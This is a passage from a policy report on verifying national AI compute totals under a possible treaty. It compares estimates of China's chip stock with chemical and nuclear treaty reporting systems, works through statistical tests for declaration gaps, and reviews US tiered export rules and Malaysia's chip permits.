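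The workload figures are rough. Corvino estimated the largest item among services, business customers' use of AI models, at 50,000 H100e by assuming that Chinese companies use 40% as much as American ones. For training, he raised the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for one model by half, because he suspects Chinese developers of underreporting. He is least sure of the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses.

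The 20% figure affects the total far more than any of these. If 30% of the stock is in use, the total falls to 1.9 million, and if 10% is, it rises to 5.6 million. Corvino based the 20% on conversations and the range that other analysts use. It has some outside support. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) cites a Tencent estimate that Chinese computing centres use less than 30% of their GPU capacity on average, but that estimate is compatible with any total above 1.9 million.

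The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips "doing anything at a given moment", but the figure he divides by it already includes idle chips. The 128,000 training chips, for example, are unused for eight months of the year. At an average moment, services use 237,000 H100e and training uses about 34,000. Dividing the sum of these by 20% gives 1.36 million, less than half of his answer.

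Remote access is also hard to remove from this estimate, because Corvino counts the computing Chinese services need and the workload data don't show which of the chips are abroad. Subtracting ChinaTalk's million or so rented H100e would leave about 1.8 million, but the result would depend partly on the supply count it was meant to test.

### Chips that never cross a border

Chinese-made chips make up half of the 1.82 million H100e in ChinaTalk's domestic count. They are also the largest gap in foreign records, because foreign customs offices don't record chips that a Chinese company designs, makes and installs in China.

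Huawei makes about three quarters of this computing power. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Foreign records could still cover many of those chips, because at least some 910Cs contained TSMC dies and South Korean memory.

That is changing as the stockpiles run out. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with combined computing power equal to 880,000 H100s, and breaks them down by where their memory comes from.

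| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung memory and smuggled memory | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

The 990,000 chips in the first and third rows need no foreign memory. At about half an H100 each, they total roughly 500,000 H100e, twice the example threshold. The memory makers' delivery records, which were a good check on Huawei's earlier chips, would show none of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining stockpile of foreign memory in 2026, after which those records will be useful mainly for detecting smuggled memory.

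Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. But half of that total comes from another press report about Huawei's plans for the 950PR, so both figures may be based on what Huawei hopes to make. A certifier would need SMIC's production logs and the Chinese memory makers' delivery records, and China would have to agree to provide them. ChinaTalk suggests stock-market filings could help with the smaller designers, since several plan to sell shares.

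### Testing a year's growth

A certifier can also check whether China obtained enough chips to explain the growth in its official total. That total rose from MIIT's 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 to the 2,185 reported a year later, an increase of 1,397 EFLOPS, or about 1.41 million H100e.

At the H100e ratings ChinaTalk uses, Huawei's 2025 shipments equaled about 550,000 H100e. Half of that plus half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is about 715,000. Smuggling at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025 would have added 480,000. To supply the rest, smaller Chinese designers would have needed to sell about as much computing power in one year as ChinaTalk attributes to them in total.

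The known supply can therefore just about explain the growth, but only if the smuggled chips are included. This is some evidence that the official figures count them. The evidence isn't strong, because MIIT may have surveyed more sites in 2026 or counted older hardware it had missed before, and operators may have switched on chips they bought before June 2025. According to Tao, the market research firm IDC had forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. The official total was 53% higher.

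### Horinger from above

Satellite images offer evidence that doesn't depend on Chinese sales records. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses them to follow the construction of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026 one building had a crane over it and cooling towers with no visible water vapour. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so Epoch AI judged it operational. A third building followed in August, bringing the site to an estimated 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 104,000 by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

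The images are better evidence of power than of chips. The size and number of the cooling units indicate how much heat they can remove. For four buildings, one of which wasn't yet running, this came to 286 megawatts, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, so the cooling estimate is plausible. Epoch AI then assumes that about 76% of the rack space is full, the rate reported for the surrounding district:

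286 megawatts × 76% ≈ 217 megawatts

This agrees with its projection of 216 megawatts for the four buildings.

To convert power into computing, the researchers assumed that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, based on Huawei's estimated sales and the usual delay before installation. Because the Horinger figure relies on those sales estimates, it can't independently confirm Huawei's output. According to Xataka, Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, so the same 170 megawatts could run roughly 200,000 H100e of them. Satellites can't show which chips are installed, but an inspector could find out by reading the labels on a few servers.

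The Horinger district has 146,000 petaflops of intelligent computing, according to official documents cited by ABC Color. That is about 148,000 H100e if measured at 16 bits, or 74,000 at 8 bits. The Huawei site alone would exceed the 8-bit figure, and the district has 62 data-centre projects at various stages, which again favours 16 bits. The evidence is weak, though, because the local total may date from before the Huawei site's third building opened, when the site had about 41,000 H100e.

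Horinger accounts for only about 4% of the official national total for June. According to 高, China reported 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips at the end of 2025. A certifier would therefore have to study dozens of large sites and would still miss the smaller ones. For this reason, the Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on individual clusters, treats the Chinese totals as lower bounds.

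### How much the agreement proves

ChinaTalk says the match between its two estimates suggests it may be on the right track, though Corvino adds that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The second possibility deserves more weight. If both methods were sound and their published ranges were 90% ranges, their central estimates would fall within 5% of each other only about 9% of the time. A match that close is mostly luck and doesn't show that the total is accurate to within 5%. The estimates would not have matched if the idle time had been counted only once.

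The official figure and the supply count are more informative together, because a government survey and an outside tally of imported, smuggled and Chinese-made chips are unlikely to share the same mistakes. Together they make it unlikely that China's domestic total was five times higher or lower than 1.9 million H100e in early 2026. But two errors could offset each other. Suppose MIIT missed all 452,000 smuggled H100e and included 450,000 H100e of old or minor hardware that ChinaTalk left out. The totals would almost match, even though a quarter of each came from chips missing from the other. A breakdown by chip model would show this, so a treaty should require one even if the certifier published only the total.

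The agreement may not have lasted, either. ChinaTalk's figures from November 2026 show China renting 1.2 million H100e, about a fifth of its compute, which implies some 4.8 million inside the country. That is twice the higher of the official totals for June. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and they are several months later than the official ones, but growth at the recent pace would explain only a small part of the gap.

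With a threshold of 250,000 H100e, the differences between these counts don't affect China's classification, because even 0.95 million would put it far into the upper tier. If the threshold were 2 million, China would be below it by the official March figure and just above it by the supply count that includes Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

Chinese officials now present the total as an achievement, and CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) leads with the country's world ranking. If a treaty gave them a reason to report less, the figures already published would limit how much they could understate the total. A government that announced 2,185 EFLOPS in 2026 would have to explain a declaration of 1,200 a year later.

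## Chemical and nuclear treaties: what happens when reports do not match

China's official computing total can differ from outside counts by hundreds of thousands of H100e, and no treaty yet defines how large a gap must be to count against a state. Two older arms control systems have had to settle similar questions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international body compares what exporting and importing governments report about the same trade. Under nuclear safeguards, inspectors compare the uranium or plutonium that a plant should hold with the amount they find.

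### Most chemical transfers don't match

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states and sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that industry also uses, some in very large quantities. Every year each member reports how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it imported from and exported to every other country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, then compares the exporter's figure with the importer's. These are mirror statistics again, except that both governments know in advance that the OPCW will compare their figures.

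For about 70% of the larger chemical transfers declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the exporting and importing states' reports do not match. The figures for 2023 come from OPCW (2025), those for 2022 from OPCW (2024), and those for 2019 from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022).

| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the reporting threshold | With discrepancies | Share | States involved |
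|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

A "transfer" here appears to mean a year's trade in one chemical between two countries, not a single shipment. In 2023, 124 states traded Schedule 3 chemicals, so the 89 states with discrepancies were probably most of those that traded. It seems unlikely that so many governments were hiding something. A treaty certifier who investigated every mismatch would probably have to investigate most of the trading states.

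Schedule 1 chemicals have a much better record. States reported 29 transfers for 2023, and both sides had notified and declared 28 of them. For 2022 the figure was nine out of ten. States report each transfer individually, before it happens. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records a single Schedule 1 import to the UK, which the government notified to the OPCW in advance. With so few transfers, officials can also check each one by hand, so the same rule might work less well for thousands of server shipments. Still, the Schedule 1 record is some evidence for the MIRI draft's requirement that states announce each chip transfer 14 days ahead.

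### A threshold in tonnes

The OPCW ignores small differences. According to the Stimson Center, a discrepancy exists if one state declares a transfer above a threshold and the other declares nothing, or if their declared figures differ by more than that threshold. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) gives four thresholds: 1 kilogram for the most tightly controlled part of Schedule 2, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne for the rest of that schedule, and 30 tonnes for Schedule 3.

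These amounts stay the same however large the trade is, which partly explains why so many transfers fail the test. States traded about 579,000 tonnes of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in 2023. If nearly all of that was in the 807 larger transfers, they averaged about 700 tonnes each, and a 30-tonne difference would be about 4% of the average. Two governments could differ by that much even if both kept fairly good records.

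An AI treaty with a fixed threshold would have the same problem. With a threshold of 1,000 H100e, a 1% error would flag a trade of more than 100,000 H100e. Raising the threshold to 20,000 would avoid most of these false alarms, but a small country could then lose track of its entire stock without anyone noticing.

### Commas, mixtures and New Year shipments

The OPCW guidance lists the usual causes of discrepancies, all of which can occur without bad faith. Drafting errors are among the most frequent. For example, officials enter litres instead of kilograms, or kilograms instead of tonnes. Some countries use a comma as a decimal point, so "1,500 tonnes" can mean one and a half tonnes or one and a half thousand.

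Other mismatches come from rules that differ between countries. The Convention doesn't require states to declare mixtures containing 30% or less of certain chemicals, but a state may set a stricter limit. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporter counts every mixture above 10% and declares 25.8 tonnes, while the importer counts only those above 30% and declares 21 tonnes. Their figures differ by 4.8 tonnes even though both have followed the treaty. The same would happen with chips if Taiwan counted every server with an accelerator and Malaysia counted only servers with eight.

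Exemptions for small traders have a similar effect. A government is supposed to add up all its companies' trade before comparing it with the threshold, but some apply the threshold to each company separately. In another OPCW example, this leads one state to declare 1.2 tonnes and its partner 2.6. The UK has no minimum, so it collects figures from many small users. In 2025, 253 British organisations reported activities below the normal thresholds, compared with nine that made full Schedule 2 declarations and none that made Schedule 3 declarations. A country this thorough may have more discrepancies, because its partners leave out trade that it has counted.

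Small buyers could also add up under an AI treaty. If a state exempted 5,000 companies that each owned ten H100s, its declaration would be 50,000 H100e too low.

A shipment in transit at New Year creates a discrepancy in both years. Goods that only pass through a country can also appear under the wrong destination, and a government may not know what has entered its free ports.

One transfer can produce three discrepancies. In the OPCW's example, the exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture that has its own registry number, while the importer declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The totals agree, but none of the three entries has a match. The same mismatch would occur if one customs office recorded a server as one machine and its partner recorded eight accelerators and a box of parts.

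The Convention's members have tried to make their reporting more uniform, and the WTO describes guidance they adopted to reduce discrepancies. The OPCW's reply guidance cites a 2008 decision on import and export data. Fifteen years after that decision, the reports for about 70% of transfers still didn't match, which suggests that agreeing on definitions isn't enough unless customs offices and companies apply them.

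### How the OPCW resolves a discrepancy

The OPCW writes to the states involved, and each one checks its records and chooses a cause from a list on a reply form. If it chooses a drafting error, a misidentified chemical or a wrong quantity, it agrees to let the OPCW amend its declaration. If the cause is a shipment around New Year, the declarations stay as they are and the OPCW subtracts the amount from both years' discrepancies. A state that finds nothing wrong selects "not identified", which confirms its original figure.

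States can settle a discrepancy without explaining all of it. In the OPCW's example, state A declares exports of 55 tonnes of one Schedule 3 chemical and state B declares imports of 20. State A then finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical. The difference falls from 35 tonnes to 15, which is below the 30-tonne threshold, so the OPCW no longer counts it as a discrepancy and nobody has to account for the remaining 15 tonnes.

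The procedure makes it easy for honest governments to correct mistakes. It would be riskier in a treaty where the total decided a state's tier. If the letter gave the size of the gap, a dishonest government could blame a typing error and change its figure just enough to close the case. To prevent this, a certifier could ask for invoices and customs entries before revealing what the other side had reported.

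If both states stand by their figures, the guidance provides only for further consultation. Any member can request a challenge inspection of another, but none did so in 2024. Exports to countries outside the Convention can't be checked against import figures, because the importing government files no declaration. Seven members reported such exports of Schedule 3 chemicals for 2023. An AI treaty would have many more of these unmatched exports if a major importer stayed out.

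Most of the OPCW's routine inspections also find incomplete paperwork. After 108 of its 200 industrial inspections in 2024, it recommended that states provide further information in their declarations. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and three more were at sites that were on the inspection list only because of declaration errors. Even so, the OPCW recorded no "uncertainties" that year, so it evidently treats missing information as normal.

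Syria's case shows how long a serious dispute can last. An OPCW team has been working on gaps in Syria's initial declaration since 2014. Each gap remains an "outstanding issue" until Syria provides enough information to close it, and some were still open when the government fell in December 2024. The OPCW says it could not establish the full extent of the chemical weapons programme until then. A certifier would need a rule for setting a tier while a dispute was open. It could use the higher figure until the state explained the gap, but this would punish a country like Thailand in the Super Micro example, which might not know where the missing chips had gone.

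Even ordinary cases take too long for a market growing as fast as AI chips. States must declare each year's trade within 90 days of the year's end, but only 76 of the 102 that filed in 2024 met the deadline. The OPCW published its totals for 2023 in November 2025. If the world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would by then have been more than five times as large as at the end of 2023.

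### Export reports to the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspections originally concentrated on material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives it more information and access.

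States with an Additional Protocol report their exports of certain nuclear equipment and materials, such as parts for uranium centrifuges and very pure graphite, within 60 days of the end of each quarter. Each report gives the item, quantity, date and intended place of use. The importing state doesn't have to file a matching report, but the IAEA can ask it to confirm a particular export.

This arrangement would suit chips better than the OPCW's in several ways. Quarterly reports would be more up to date. A few exporting countries would do most of the paperwork, and the certifier could question only the largest or most unusual deliveries. The intended place of use is also more helpful than a billing address, although the Super Micro case suggests that a buyer can lie about it. The weakness is that an importer who sees the exporter's figure before answering can agree with it. The OPCW's two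 separate declarations produce many false alarms, but neither government has to know what the other wrote.

The IAEA also studies attempted purchases that were never completed. It set up a unit to analyse nuclear trade after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network was exposed in 2004. Governments and companies can voluntarily report suspicious enquiries to it, including those the supplier turned down. A refused order leaves no invoice or customs entry, but it may show what a buyer is looking for. A report of the $170 million server order that one company's compliance staff blocked in 2023 could have been useful to a chip certifier, since the same buyers might have tried another supplier.

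These reports supplement the accounts of individual nuclear plants. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) describes a greater emphasis on considering the "State as a whole", so a strange purchase can prompt questions even if every declared plant's accounts balance. A country's chip total needs to be checked in the same way, because a perfect inventory of the declared data centres would not reveal an undeclared one.

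### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear accountants call the gap between the expected and the measured stock "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the formula, which is the stock balance with a physical count at each end:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,950 and has 540 at the end. It should have 550, so its "material unaccounted for" (MUF) is 10 kilograms. That sounds alarming, because the IAEA uses 8 kilograms as the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb.

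But a plant that processes plutonium in liquids and powders can't measure it exactly, and some of it sticks to pipes. If the combined measurement error is about 1% of the 8,000 kilograms, the standard error, or typical size of a chance difference, is 80 kilograms. A MUF of 10 kilograms is then only an eighth of a standard error and means very little. The test is:

*z* = MUF ÷ standard error of MUF

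If nothing is missing and the errors follow a normal distribution, *z* will exceed 1.64 about 5% of the time. At this plant, the accounts would have to show a loss of about 130 kilograms, enough for 16 bombs, for *z* to exceed 1.64. This is why the IAEA also relies on cameras and seals. Unlike a criminal investigator, it does not have to establish who took the material or why.

The Department of Energy distinguishes bulk material from countable items, such as sealed fuel rods. Some material unaccounted for (MUF) is normal for bulk material. For items, MUF should be zero, and any other figure indicates a problem, such as an accounting mistake. Chips are items, so under a treaty with a full register of serial numbers, a certifier could expect to find every chip. But a certifier who works from revenue, customs values or estimated scrappage is using uncertain quantities and needs the test for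 bulk material.

### An invented state near a threshold

Take a treaty with a tier threshold of 500,000 H100e, twice the one in the earlier examples, and a state that declares 430,000. Suppliers shipped it 560,000, and it has re-exported 60,000 and retired 20,000:

560,000 − 60,000 − 20,000 = 480,000 H100e

The declaration is 50,000 short. Whether that matters depends on the errors in the other three numbers. Those errors are much larger if the numbers come from ordinary commercial records than if they come from lists of serial numbers.

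| | Quantity (H100e) | Error, ordinary records | Error, serial numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier shipments | 560,000 | 5%, or 28,000 | 1%, or 5,600 |
| Re-exports | 60,000 | 25%, or 15,000 | 5%, or 3,000 |
| Retired chips | 20,000 | 50%, or 10,000 | 50%, or 10,000 |
| Balance | 480,000 | about 33,300 | about 11,800 |

The errors in the last row are smaller than the sums of those above them because independent errors partly cancel out. To combine them, the certifier squares each one, adds the squares and takes the square root. With ordinary records:

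√(28,000² + 15,000² + 10,000²) ≈ 33,300

*z* = 50,000 ÷ 33,300 ≈ 1.5

This *z* is below 1.64, so the gap is not statistically significant at the 5% level. An honest state would have a shortfall at least this large about 7% of the time. If the certifier also wanted to catch states that reported too much, the threshold would rise to 1.96 in either direction, and the gap would fall further short of it.

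The state's tier is uncertain too. The balance is only 20,000, or 0.6 standard errors, below the 500,000 threshold. Without other evidence, the certifier would have to accept a chance of about 27% that the true stock was over the threshold. It can't show either that the state lied or that the state belongs in the lower tier.

With serial numbers, the standard error falls to about 11,800 and *z* rises to 4.2. An honest state would show a gap this large far less than once in 10,000 cases, so something is clearly wrong with the declaration or the records. The state probably still belongs in the lower tier, because the threshold is now 1.7 standard errors above the balance and there is only about a 5% chance that the true stock is above the threshold.

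A treaty therefore needs separate rules for a false declaration and for a change of tier. If the only penalty were a move to the upper tier, this state could omit 50,000 H100e with no consequence. It might do so to make room for next year's purchases, since by declaring 430,000 it could add 70,000 before it appeared to reach the threshold.

### Finding the most useful record to improve

With ordinary records, supplier shipments account for 71% of the uncertainty, measured by the squared errors, so replacing those records with serial numbers is clearly worthwhile. Retired chips then account for 71% of the remaining uncertainty, although they are by far the smallest quantity in the balance. Better certificates of destruction that cut the retirement error from 50% to 10% would reduce the overall standard error from 11,800 to about 6,700. If the balance were still 480,000, the chance that the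 state was over the threshold would fall to about 0.1%.

A physical inventory can help almost as much as serial numbers. Nuclear plants measure their stock regularly, which keeps old errors from staying in their accounts indefinitely. Suppose inspectors had counted 300,000 H100e in the invented state a year earlier, with an error of 1%. Since then it had received 240,000, re-exported 40,000 and retired 20,000, with the same percentage errors as the ordinary records. The balance would still be 480,000, but the standard error would be about 18,800 instead of 33,300. The 50,000 gap would then be 2.7 standard errors, enough to pass the test without suppliers' serial numbers.

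Failing to find a significant gap is weak evidence of honesty. Suppose a state with 540,000 H100e declares 490,000 to stay in the lower tier, and the standard errors are the same as before. The certifier would catch it 44% of the time with ordinary records and more than 99% of the time with serial numbers. With ordinary records, a government willing to take a risk might decide that it would probably escape detection.

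The certifier could catch more cheats by accepting weaker evidence, but it would also accuse more honest states. Even at the 5% significance level, testing 100 honest states would flag about five each year. A significant result should therefore lead to questions and inspections, with penalties only if those confirm that chips are missing from the declaration.

### Why diversion escapes the test

The standard error describes mistakes that are equally likely to make a figure too high or too low. Diversion pushes the balance in one direction, which the calculation can't detect.

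Suppose the invented state has told the truth and holds exactly 430,000 H100e. Another 50,000 were supposed to go there, but a trader sent them elsewhere with false papers. The suppliers recorded every serial number, price and chip model correctly. Their 1% error measures how accurately they counted the chips they sold, not whether the chips stayed where the papers said. Serial numbers would make the certifier almost certain, wrongly, that the state had lied, while ordinary records would have given it too little evidence to accuse the state.

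Smuggling into the state has the opposite effect. If the state had secretly acquired 40,000 H100e, the balance would still be 480,000, but its true stock would be 520,000, which is over the threshold. The certifier would still report a 95% chance that the state belonged in the lower tier.

More records help only if their errors are independent. If ten suppliers each ship 56,000 H100e and make unrelated errors of 5%, the error in the total is about 8,900. If all ten use the same conversion from servers to H100e, and it is wrong by 5%, their errors don't cancel and the total is wrong by 28,000. A certifier who treated those ten reports as independent would be much too confident in the total.

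A certifier could add an allowance for diversion to the balance, but Epoch AI's worldwide smuggling estimate is already very uncertain, and a figure for one country would be mostly guesswork. Matching serial numbers with the state's own list and checking electricity records would help more, because neither depends on the papers the trader falsified.

### Chips compared with chemicals and uranium

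Serial numbers give chips an advantage over chemicals and nuclear material. A tonne of a Schedule 3 chemical mixes with other tonnes, and a factory may turn it into plastic within days. States don't have to report how much of it they consume, so the OPCW can compare trade figures but can't calculate what a country should still have. A chip stays identifiable for as long as it exists, and an operator has no legitimate reason to turn it into something else.

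A label is easier to fake than a material. Inspectors can identify uranium by measuring its radiation, but they cannot confirm what a server is from its serial number alone, because someone could have attached a false one.

Chips also lose importance as better ones appear. Plutonium made in 1960 is still dangerous, so an old error in a nuclear account still matters. But an error of 50,000 H100e from 2023 might be a small part of a state's stock by 2028, and it would matter even less if the parties raised the threshold as the world's computing power grew.

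The chemical and nuclear treaties can track material mainly by its location because a state cannot remotely use material held in another country. An AI treaty that did the same would miss the compute a state rents abroad and uses over the internet.

AI compute involves a more manageable number of sites than the chemical industry does. By the end of 2024, 80 states had declared 5,502 chemical facilities, and the OPCW inspected only about 3% of the largest group that year. Far fewer factories make advanced AI chips, and most of a country's compute may be in a few dozen large data centres. Inspectors could visit all of those in a year.

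OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) calls for a production range from each Schedule 3 plant instead of an exact amount, which helps protect the owner's business secrets. One range runs from 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes. States report their national totals separately as quantities. An AI treaty could similarly publish a range for each data centre, but the certifier would still need exact figures in confidence. With ranges as wide as the OPCW's, a single site could hold anywhere from 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, and the 50,000 H100e missing from the invented state's declaration would fit within that range.

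## The 2025 US country tiers and the power of chip-producing states

The OPCW and the IAEA answer to all the members of their treaties, but in January 2025 the US government drew up something close to a system of compute tiers on its own and planned to count the chips itself. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, sorted countries by how many advanced AI chips they could buy. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes three groups of countries.

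| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The US and 18 allies | Generally unrestricted |
| Middle | All other countries | Up to a national cap, with several exemptions |
| Bottom | 25 embargoed destinations, including China | Almost none |

The 2025 US tiers determined how much compute a country could get, whereas a treaty would assign a state's tier based on the compute it had. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), countries in the top group had strong technology protections and had industries "aligned with the national security and foreign policy interests of the United States".

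### What the national caps counted

Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). TPP is BIS's measure of computing power, and an H100 has 15,824 of it:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The White House rounded this to 50,000. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, energy and technology security.

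A country could lawfully acquire far more chips than its cap. A buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these didn't count towards the cap. Ten such buyers could import 51,000 in three years. A company that met US security standards could also apply for its own allowance of 320,000 chips over two years. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that these allowances were separate from the national caps. A country that used its whole cap, had ten small buyers and had one approved company could therefore buy about 421,000 H100s, while BIS's public tally would show 49,900.

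The tally could also have been too high, because BIS planned to count all the chips it had licensed, including any that never shipped. In the rule, BIS called each cap a limit on the "installed base", but it would have ignored every chip exported before 2025. These choices may have suited a policy of slowing exports, but a certifier who used the tally as a measure of national stock could have put many countries in the wrong tier.

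### Objections and withdrawal

Nvidia, AMD and countries outside the top group strongly opposed the rule, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. They argued that it could push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said it sent 120 nations the message that they couldn't necessarily count on the US for AI. The European Commission complained that the US was "downgrading" dozens of countries to second-tier status. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top group. Some AI companies supported the rule, Mondaq notes.

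On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Early in 2026 it considered another tiered system, based on the size of each planned installation. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have qualified for quick approval. Buyers of larger quantities would have had to admit American inspectors. An organisation with 200,000 or more in one country would have had to invest in US data centres and have its government negotiate with Washington. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March.

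BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, when it issued the rule on remote access, but the US still restricts chip exports by country. Companies already needed licences to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the new rule added five.

### How a producer could change another state's tier

A producing state can put another state in the wrong tier by giving the certifier accurate records late. Suppose a state has received 280,000 H100e and re-exported 50,000. It holds 230,000, which is below the 250,000 threshold in the earlier examples. If the US handed over the shipment records in January and the re-export records in July, the state would wrongly spend half a year in the upper tier. Such delays are realistic, since the US licence figures for China became public six months after the date they described.

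The choice of which chips to count can affect a country's tier as much as delays can. The Diffusion Rule's caps covered only the most powerful class of controlled chips, so weaker ones such as the H20 would not have counted toward a country's allowance. A state with 200,000 H100s and 500,000 H20s would be in the upper tier, with about 275,000 H100e, if H20s counted, but in the lower tier, with 200,000, if they didn't. A producer that helped write the definition could work out beforehand which countries would change tier.

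A chip-producing state can also refuse to sell. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would have applied a "policy of denial" to licence applications once a country reached its cap. If the upper tier of a treaty came with a seat on the governing council, the US could keep an importing state out by delaying one large order. Better records would not help, because the certifier's figure would already be correct.

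Finally, a chip-producing state can press other governments to keep records they would not otherwise keep. These records can make a certifier's work easier, as Malaysia's experience suggests, but the chip-producing state may also decide what they contain.

### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit for all exports, transshipment and transit of high-performance US-origin AI chips, four months after the US had asked it to monitor every Nvidia shipment, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). Chee (2025) notes in *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control* that this came a week after reports that Washington might restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia's trade ministry described the permits as a way to "close regulatory gaps", according to SpaceDaily's *Malaysia clamps down on export,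 transit of US-made AI chips* (2025). However, American pressure probably determined the timing.

The permits could show how many chips left Malaysia, a figure often missing from its stock balance, but it's unclear how complete they are. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* (2025) explains that the ministry used a section of the Strategic Trade Act that lets it control unlisted goods which may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. That section requires 30 days' notice from anyone who knows or has reason to suspect that the goods could be misused. The ministry's statement covers all exports, but a trader could argue that he suspected nothing and owed no notice, and a smuggler would not apply for a permit.

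Malaysia plans to require data centres to disclose their chips, including those that stay in the country, but only if the chips are subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Because the register would serve US purposes rather than a treaty's, it could omit a data centre in Johor with Huawei chips equivalent to 50,000 H100s, unless BIS treated those chips as controlled.

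Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that US authorities "can always check with the government" if they need confirmation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). A treaty certifier would need the same access. Malaysia would find it hard to refuse the US, because data centres have brought it nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The November 2026 rule adds an explicit threat that the Commerce Department may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or blacklisting, as The Vanguard USA reports.

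### Who checks the producers

Producing states would also have to declare their own compute, and their figures would come mostly from companies subject to their own laws. The US has the largest total, so its errors could be the largest. If it held 72% of a world stock of 20 million H100e, understating its 14.4 million by 2% would hide 288,000 H100e, more than the example threshold.

| State | Main records under its law | What they can test | Outside checks on its own total |
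|---|---|---|---|
| US | Designers' sales, export licences, cloud companies' files | Deliveries to most importing states | Taiwan's exports, South Korean memory deliveries |
| Taiwan | TSMC's production logs, customs data | World output and first destinations | American designers' orders and delivery records |
| South Korea | Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory deliveries | The maximum number of accelerators | American suppliers' sales, Taiwan's exports |
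| Netherlands | ASML's machine sales and service files | Which foundries can make advanced chips | American suppliers' sales, Taiwan's exports |
| China | Huawei's and SMIC's production, import entries | Chinese-made chips, smuggled imports | Satellite images, foreign records of imported parts |

ASML is the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Its records can show that a foundry has the equipment to make AI processors, but not whether the foundry used it for those or for phone chips. The records may be most useful for China, where ASML has sold many older machines and a certifier can't get SMIC's production logs.

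Foreign records make the American total easier to check, because most of the chips in it come from Taiwan and use South Korean memory. To hide 288,000 H100e, the US would need Taiwanese records to show that the chips went elsewhere or were never made. China could hide the same amount more easily, because Huawei's newer chips with Chinese memory may leave no foreign sales record.

However, Taiwan and South Korea are not fully independent of the US government. The Diffusion Rule extended US authority over foreign-made chips to advanced AI chips bound for any country. BIS kept this extension when it removed most of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The table's four producers other than China were also in the rule's top group. A government outside that group might reasonably doubt that TSMC's and Nvidia's records are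 two separate sources.

### Taiwan's missing entry

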